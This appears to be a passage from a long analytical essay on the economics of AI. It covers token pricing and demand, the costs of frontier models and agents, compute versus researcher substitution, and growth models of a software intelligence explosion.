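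The estimate has a standard error of 0.22. Part of the response isn't a decision by customers, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate also relies on day-to-day price changes, so it would not include the demand from a company that takes a year to build a product around a newly affordable model. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether spending rises over longer periods.

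The study also found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models fell little. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, it seemed to add to total use without displacing popular models. This suggests that a better model may mostly lead existing customers to upgrade, while a cheap one is used for new work, though these are only two launches in a market that was growing anyway.

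### Tokens and bills in 2025 and 2026

Over a full year, use has grown much faster than the short-run estimates imply. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). These figures imply that spending rose about 2.75-fold.

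If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But models also improved, and more companies adopted them. Bain's analysts say that companies tend to upgrade to better models instead of keeping the savings, that agents use more tokens per request, and that teams assign harder work once they trust a model. So much of the growth probably came from customers wanting more AI at any given price. If so, cheaper inference alone would not keep spending rising, and models would also have to keep improving.

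The prices customers paid on OpenRouter fit this explanation. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token stayed roughly flat during 2025, even though the price of a given level of performance fell steeply. Meanwhile, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a general capability index. Customers used the savings to buy better models, but rarely the best. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from models scoring about 0.6, while the best available scored above 0.7. Programmers used much stronger models than translators did.

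In 2026 some business customers began to economise. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending:

- The average price that US businesses paid fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 per million tokens to 68 cents.
- Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.
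- The top 1% of spenders, who paid about $7,200 per employee per month, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

When the price falls 41%, a business has to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. The biggest spenders evidently didn't increase their use that much. Uber spent its whole annual AI budget in four months, according to Rogelberg, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Anthropic's total revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, though cuts at some large customers may have slowed that growth.

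Rogelberg also reports that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, based on an index from the company Silicon Data. But Citadel Securities (2026) explains that this index tracks the price and mix of tokens, not the number of tokens customers buy. The index could rise simply because customers moved to more expensive models.

Ranking models by tokens processed and by spending can give very different results. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at six times the average price of open ones. At those averages, closed models received about 96% of the spending. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (September 2026) reported that the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna processed nearly 12 trillion tokens in a month on OpenRouter, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol still brought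 in more money if its average token cost more than seven times as much as Luna's, and list prices suggest that the difference was considerably larger.

The 25-fold growth in the headline is the one-year increase in paid tokens on OpenRouter. Some of that growth came from customers who moved to OpenRouter from other sellers, so the figure overstates growth in the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all inference.

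### The cost of using the best model

Customers who always want the best model may not save anything, even though last year's performance gets cheaper every quarter. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but flagship prices showed no clear trend.

Anthropic's prices rose and then fell within a few months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the company's Opus model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the performance gain at 5.7%. The newest version is 20% cheaper, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With three input tokens for every output token, that averages $16 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The best model's token price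 has therefore fallen a little more than twofold since then, while the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell about 310-fold in 21 months. Today's best models also use many more tokens on a hard task.

The premium for the last few points of performance is large. These scores and costs are for the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported them:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
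|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | $0.05 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57 | $0.09 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | $0.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.69 |

Raising the index score from 57 to 61 multiplies the cost by about six, and raising it from 61 to 66 multiplies the cost by nearly seven. The cost also depends on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same model at $10.85 per task on a harder version of the index.

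### Whether Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said the model was about 25% cheaper than Fable 5 for typical workloads and up to 45% cheaper for work that relies heavily on agents (ITPro, *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*). But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task rose 20%, from $3.14 for Fable 5 to $3.76 for Fable 5.1. It later revised the Fable 5.1 figure to $3.69, a rise of 18%.

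Anthropic had cut only one price. Reading a million cached tokens now cost 25 cents instead of $1, while new input and output cost the same as before. If the amount of input stays the same, the change in the bill is:

**new bill / old bill = 1 − 0.75c + (g − 1)s**

Here c is the share of the old bill spent on cached reads, s is the share spent on output, and g is the ratio of new output tokens to old. If an agent's bill is 60% cached reads and 20% output, and the new model produces 10% more output tokens, the bill falls by 43%. If the bill is 30% cached reads and 60% output, and the new model produces 70% more output tokens, the bill rises by about 20%.

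Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort, where Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. The cheaper cache saved about $1.40 per task, but the extra output cost more than that. Bray (2026) writes in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* that Anthropic had measured its own customers' traffic at default effort, which is lower. Bray also thinks that the Artificial Analysis tests use almost no caching. But saving $1.40 at 75 cents per million tokens requires nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task, which suggests otherwise.

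The effort settings explain much of the disagreement. Bray lists these results for Fable 5.1:

| Effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 58 | $0.77 |
| Medium | 60 | $1.00 |
| High | 62 | $1.43 |
| Extra high | 65 | $2.65 |
| Maximum | 66 | $3.69 |

Fable 5 scored 62 at maximum effort for $3.14. Fable 5.1 reached the same score at high effort for 54% less, although the cost of the best result rose 18%. Anthropic's claim and the benchmark result are therefore compatible, but neither is enough to predict what a given customer will pay.

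Results from other tests vary just as widely. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports a 54% fall in the cost of a coding task at medium effort, from $5.84 to $2.68. Most of the saving comes from about 3 million cached tokens per task. Cognition has an interest in the result because it sells a coding agent that uses the model, but it expects customers to save only 10–25% on real work. In Bray's own test, two software builds with Fable 5.1 averaged $7.00 each, and two with Fable 5 averaged $6.88.

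### Small gains in accuracy on long tasks

Paying nearly seven times as much for five more points may be a poor bargain on short questions and a good one on long jobs. Suppose a job has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole job. The chance of success is p^n, so the model finishes half its jobs when:

**n = ln 0.5 / ln p**

At 99% accuracy that gives 69 steps, and at 99.9% it gives 693. A test of single steps would record an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model can now do jobs ten times as long. Customers usually want more than half their jobs to succeed, which shortens the jobs they can safely assign:

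| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, tested how well models carry out long tasks that they don't have to plan. The researchers gave each model a list that paired words with numbers, told it which words to look up at each turn, and asked it to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

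Accuracy per step also fell as the job went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant p was too optimistic. This was partly because the text got longer, and partly because the models made more mistakes when the earlier conversation contained more of them. Making the models larger did not solve the second problem, but letting them reason before answering largely did. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

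Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a mistake doesn't always ruin the job. A coding agent can run a test, notice an error and fix it. An agent that catches nine out of ten of its mistakes can do jobs about ten times as long while still making mistakes at the same rate, but the checking uses more tokens.

Toby Ord objects that charts showing AI completing longer and longer tasks leave out the cost of completing them. If a model can do jobs twice as long but each costs four times as much, the cost per hour of human work it replaces has doubled. Ord thinks the available data give some evidence that this hourly cost has been rising exponentially. If so, AI may be able to do long jobs well before it can do them for less money than a person.

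An agent's bill can grow much faster than the length of its job, even if the price per token doesn't change, because the agent rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent rereads about 2.3 million tokens over a 69-step job and about 240 million over a 693-step job. At 25 cents per million tokens, the cost of rereading rises from 59 cents to $60, or about 100-fold for a job ten times as long. Developers can reduce this cost by having the agent summarise its earlier work, at the risk of losing details.

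A rising hourly cost matters to a customer only when it approaches the cost of the alternative. If the longer job would take a skilled person ten hours at $60 an hour, or $600 in total, $60 of rereading is still cheap. Prices in Epoch AI's data fell 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, a job that costs ten times a person's wage today would cost less than the wage within a year. But those data come mostly from short questions and puzzles, and long agent jobs may not get cheaper as quickly.

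### Spending and benefit

Customers presumably expect to benefit from what they buy, but their spending doesn't measure that benefit. Companies such as Meta and Amazon encouraged employees to use more AI and ranked them by the tokens they used, but dropped the rankings in May 2026. An employee could rise in the rankings by running an agent on pointless work, which would appear in market data as demand.

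Spending can also understate the benefit. If the price of a task falls from $1 to 10 cents and a company does five times as many tasks, its bill halves. The cuts Ramp recorded could therefore mean that AI disappointed its biggest users or that they found cheaper models that served them equally well. Roytburg quotes Ramp's economist describing mid-range models as very good, which supports the second explanation.

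A company could measure the benefit of spending more on AI by giving randomly chosen teams larger AI budgets and comparing the quality and quantity of their finished work with that of other teams. Prices for results would also be more informative than prices for tokens because they would show what a finished job costs, though a customer may still pay for jobs that weren't worth doing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work.

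## Estimates of how computing capacity affects research speed

AI developers spend much of the money they get from customers and investors on computing capacity. A developer can use extra capacity to train a larger model, to run more and larger experiments to find better methods, or to run more copies of existing models as programmers and researchers. All three can speed up progress, but chips used for one are unavailable for the others. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

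### Training compute and the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

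From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth a year, so the estimated trend depends substantially on the choice of tasks. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, so the trend is weak evidence about models released since.

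Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split this growth into two parts:

**growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

Here γ measures how much the horizon lengthens when compute grows and methods stay the same. To estimate it, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. They got about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The horizon had actually grown faster than added compute alone would explain, and from the difference they inferred that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year.

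Training compute for leading models grew 4- to 5-fold a year. On a natural logarithmic scale, where growth rates can be added, 4.5-fold growth in compute is 1.50 and algorithmic progress is 1.27. This attributes 54% of the growth in time horizon to compute and 46% to algorithms. The split is very uncertain because the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9- to 37-fold a year, which puts the share of algorithms anywhere from about 31% to 71%. The estimate of γ also comes from only two model families, and the horizon levelled off somewhat in their largest models.

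### The delay if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better methods by running experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute grows more slowly. In the model they use, the 46% of progress attributed to algorithms would therefore not continue without more compute. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. In a version that also counts researchers, whose numbers keep growing, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45%.

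OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, show growth slowing from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress has to happen during the slow period. They also lengthen if each increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the one before. In that case, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

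The dates are illustrative, and large technology companies have since raised their spending plans. The more important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Researchers short of chips can design their experiments more carefully and test fewer bad ideas. If that works well, adding researchers, human or AI, can sustain progress on fixed computing capacity, but not if every good idea needs a large test. Economists would call compute and researchers substitutes in the first case, with an elasticity of substitution above one, and complements in the second, with an elasticity below one.

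Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they could see how developers responded:

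**log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)**

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, developers use six times as much compute per employee, and their spending on it triples relative to wages.

But a researcher may need tests close to the size of the best current model, and those models have grown. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows 100-fold, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. Whitfill and Wu's other specification measures research compute in such experiments instead of operations. By that measure, research compute became more expensive relative to wages, yet developers spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do with something they can't replace.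 The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra full-size experiments.

Neither result is solid. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, which makes compute and researchers complements even in the first specification. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the 2.58 estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65.

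The estimate near zero has a worse problem, because it relies on an assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes in their data, although the regression is meant to measure how developers adjust that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The estimate would be distorted if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

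Complements can still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, in which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If compute and labour have equal weight at the start, the maximum increase in research effort is:

**maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))**

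This gives 32-fold at an elasticity of 0.83, 4-fold at 0.67 and 2-fold at 0.5. Knowing only that the elasticity is below one is therefore not enough to tell whether capacity will soon hold research back. The starting point also matters, because a company with today's chips and a single researcher would gain far more from extra labour than a company with thousands of researchers.

### What small experiments can find

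If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run predicts the full-size result, a developer can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one frontier run. Small tests are sometimes enough to show which method is better. For example, a small comparison would have favoured the transformer over the LSTM, though it would have greatly underestimated the transformer's value. Small tests are more likely to miss methods that mainly keep large runs stable.

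Cheap experiments can speed up research, but their results may not hold for larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which a group of Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

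Past inventions have tended to come from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek is the main counterexample. It developed a more compact form of attention and a new reinforcement learning method with far less compute. However, rich companies can also hire better people, so this record can't show how much of the difference came from compute. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

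### AI labour inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Running models as researchers turns computing capacity directly into labour. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of that code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and thinks the fourfold estimate is somewhat too high.

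OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours of work instead. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. People still did most high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

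Both companies expect that the parts of research AI can't yet do will limit the gains. At Anthropic, reviewing code has become a bottleneck because people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it. The company also tested whether models choose better next steps than its researchers. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

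Staff estimates also have problems. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When AI makes work easier, people tend to take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have paid for four years of work to get them.

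### From more code to better models

In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) converts the growth in code into a speed-up for researchers. If AI makes coding g times as fast and people divide their time well between coding and other work, then:

**U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))**

**M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)**

If a researcher's code output grows by a factor of 8 (M = 8) and coding took half of their time before AI (β = 0.5), their overall speed-up, U, depends only slightly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. U is 2.7 if σ is 0.5, 2.8 if σ is 1, and 2.9 if σ is 2. The share of time spent coding matters much more. If it was only a quarter, U is about 1.7.

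Faster researchers are still only one input to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input and labour for one-third. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how much of the gain reaches the models:

| Measure | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Anthropic's figure | 8× |
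| Output per researcher | Coding took half of working time | 2.8× |
| Total research effort | Labour is a third of the input, with an elasticity of 1 | 1.4× |
| Growth of time horizon | Algorithms account for 46% of it | 1.2× |

Producing eight times as much code could therefore make models improve only 20% faster, at least at first. The table leaves out the possibility that AI improves the choice of experiments, which would save compute as well as labour.

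### Anthropic's rate of improvement

METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

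If researchers' output rose 12-fold, the table's assumptions give 1.6, which is within METR's interval but below its central estimate. The table may give too little weight to labour, or something besides AI may have contributed.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a contribution from compute used for other purposes, such as experiments or AI labour. Anthropic's estimated spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Some of the effect that METR attributes to AI also depends on computing capacity, because AI agents need chips to run.

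Outsiders can't check much of this. METR had access for about 11 weeks, and its team disagreed about some of the conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also says a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, could explain the public models alone, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

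### Separating inputs that grew together

Compute, staff and AI assistance all grew at the same time, so past trends can't isolate the effect of capacity. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after 2022 show the difficulty. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while they put algorithmic progress at about threefold. Two opposite explanations fit these numbers equally well:

- Algorithmic efficiency depends only on compute, and is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.85.
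- Algorithmic efficiency depends only on staff, and is proportional to staff numbers raised to the power 1.3.

If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would stop under the first explanation and continue unchanged under the second. Any mixture of the two would fit the data equally well. AI assistance is a third input, and it has grown even faster.

Ho and Whitfill derive their two-thirds share for compute from how OpenAI divides its research budget. This method assumes that the company spends each dollar where it helps most. The budget split reflects what managers believe about the value of compute and labour, and they may be wrong.

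An experiment could vary compute independently of labour. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying both labour and compute at random, possibly using AI agents instead of extra staff to save money. If doubling either input alone adds little progress but doubling both adds a lot, the inputs are complements. The cheapest version is to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect in each case.

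Only a few companies could afford to test methods at frontier scale in these experiments. Teams in the same company also share discoveries, which would make a well-supplied team look less productive, relative to the others, than it is. A trial lasting a few months would miss slower adjustments, such as learning to work with fewer chips.

In August 2026, new security rules restricted research on OpenAI's Astra model. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips and made up about 85% of the drop. This suggests they had plenty of uses for more compute. Because total capacity barely changed, we can't tell from this how much those uses would have improved the next model.

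Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want developers to publish more internal data, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

### Limits on the growth of capacity

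Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table starts from METR's 131-day doubling time and shows how it would change if all kinds of compute grew more slowly. One column is for the case where algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, and the other is for the case where it continues at its old pace and accounts for 46% of the growth.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Doubling time if algorithms keep their pace |
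|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | 131 days | 131 days |
| 2× a year | 226 days | 169 days |
| 1.5× a year | 386 days | 204 days |
| None | No further doubling | 285 days |

For a mild slowdown, the two assumptions give fairly similar results. The disagreement about substitution matters most if capacity nearly stops growing.

The supply of chips probably won't limit the size of a single training run soon. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and the world's computing capacity 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the total would rise by about a third each year and would take over seven years to grow tenfold. A shortage of chips would affect experiments and AI labour first, since they use most of the research capacity.

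Power and building sites are a more local problem. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, electricity grid expansion and the connections between chips as possible limits, but doesn't estimate when any of them would take effect. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared with the more than $3 trillion that five technology companies have committed. Losing a tenth of each year's new capacity would only reduce annual growth from 3.3-fold to about 3.1-fold. If algorithmic progress also slowed, the 131-day doubling time would lengthen by about eight days.

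Money looks like a firmer limit on capacity growth. If chips deliver 30% more performance per dollar each year, growing capacity 3.3-fold a year requires spending to grow about 2.5-fold a year. World spending would then rise from roughly $1 trillion in 2026 to about $16 trillion in 2029, around half of current annual US output. Capacity growth will therefore probably slow before 2030, unless AI greatly increases economic output or chips improve much faster.

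Computing capacity is slow to grow or shrink because it takes a long time to build. Developers order most of it a year or more ahead and pay much more for capacity at short notice. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument from Epoch AI that lead times are getting longer, which would slow growth further. Even if AI agents suddenly became much better at research, their developer would have to run them mostly on chips it had already ordered, and take many of those chips away from experiments or customers.

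## Growth models with separate terms for capability and efficiency

A developer that can't get more chips can still improve its software. If AI does much of the software research, and each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, progress could keep accelerating even if computing capacity and human staff stayed fixed. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the term "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several possible feedback loops, of which only the software loop needs no new hardware.

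### Research effort as a single quantity

Most models of such an explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

**yearly improvement in technology = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)**

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent β is above zero and makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. If λ and β are both one, research effort must double each time technology doubles to maintain the same percentage growth rate.

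R is a single number, so the growth model has to convert all researchers into a common unit and add them up. It therefore implies that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could equal a strong one, and cheaper inference makes copies easier to add.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used the single-quantity approach to ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research. In their simplest example, every AI researcher is identical and writes one paper a month. Papers make the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later one takes more:

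| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows down. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up, and even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then.

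Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 53 months when r is 0.7, 10 months when it is 1, and 2.7 months when it is 3.

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. Because those figures mostly leave out new capabilities, they raised the range to between 1 and 4. For this adjustment, they counted a capability gain as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubled efficiency would. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past improvements had come while computing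 capacity was growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and the second moves the bottom of the range below the threshold of one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds that estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

### Why both margins have to improve

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with a set of research tasks, all of which somebody has to do. AI can do a share α of them, which is its capability. On those tasks, the developer's chips supply as much labour as X human researchers, where X is efficiency multiplied by a fixed amount of inference compute. L people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one, and research capacity is:

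**R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to:

**R = 1 / ( α²/X + (1−α)²/L )**

The formula holds as long as the people have nothing better to do than the tasks AI can't. Once AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with automated tasks, capacity is simply L + X. With 100 human researchers, the simplified version gives these results:

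| | AI labour (X) | Tasks AI can do (α) | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold | 1,000 | 50% | 364 |
| Capability rises | 100 | 90% | 200 |
| Both rise | 1,000 | 90% | 1,099 |
| Capability rises again | 1,000 | 99% | 1,100 |

A tenfold gain in efficiency less than doubles research capacity, because people still have to do half the tasks. Unlimited AI labour would raise capacity only to 400. In general, the ceiling is L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), and only greater capability can raise it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that don't become more productive limit total output.

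Greater capability alone does not increase research capacity here, because the chips still supply the labour of only 100 researchers, and spreading that labour over more tasks leaves less for each one. Greater capability does help a developer that already has plenty of AI labour. It triples research capacity between the second row and the fourth, but the last row shows that this gain soon runs out.

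To turn this into a theory of growth, Tadepalli assumes that a 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. An explosion then requires two conditions:

**efficiency returns = λη / β > 1**

**capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1**

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, much like Eth and Davidson's r. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. The lower of the two eventually determines the rate of progress, so no amount of progress on one can make up for a failure on the other. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which summarises a related model of the whole economy, finds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from tasks that only people can do.

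### The calibration

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β directly. Over a period of steady growth, however, the unknown units cancel and the returns become ratios of growth rates:

**efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R**

**capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1−σ) × g_R)**

| Input | Value | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year |
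| g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Research staff grow 2.4-fold a year |
| g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's time horizon grows 6.9-fold a year |
| s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Share of horizon growth due to software |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | How quickly work thins out in longer tasks |
| σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Elasticity of substitution between tasks |

The growth rates are natural logarithms. Efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Capability returns are (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86), or 3.47 with these rounded inputs. Tadepalli reports 3.45.

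Capability is harder to measure than efficiency because nobody has published a list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The effect of a longer horizon then depends on how much research work lies in long tasks. In 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times, the share of working time in tasks above a given length falls steeply beyond four hours. At that rate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

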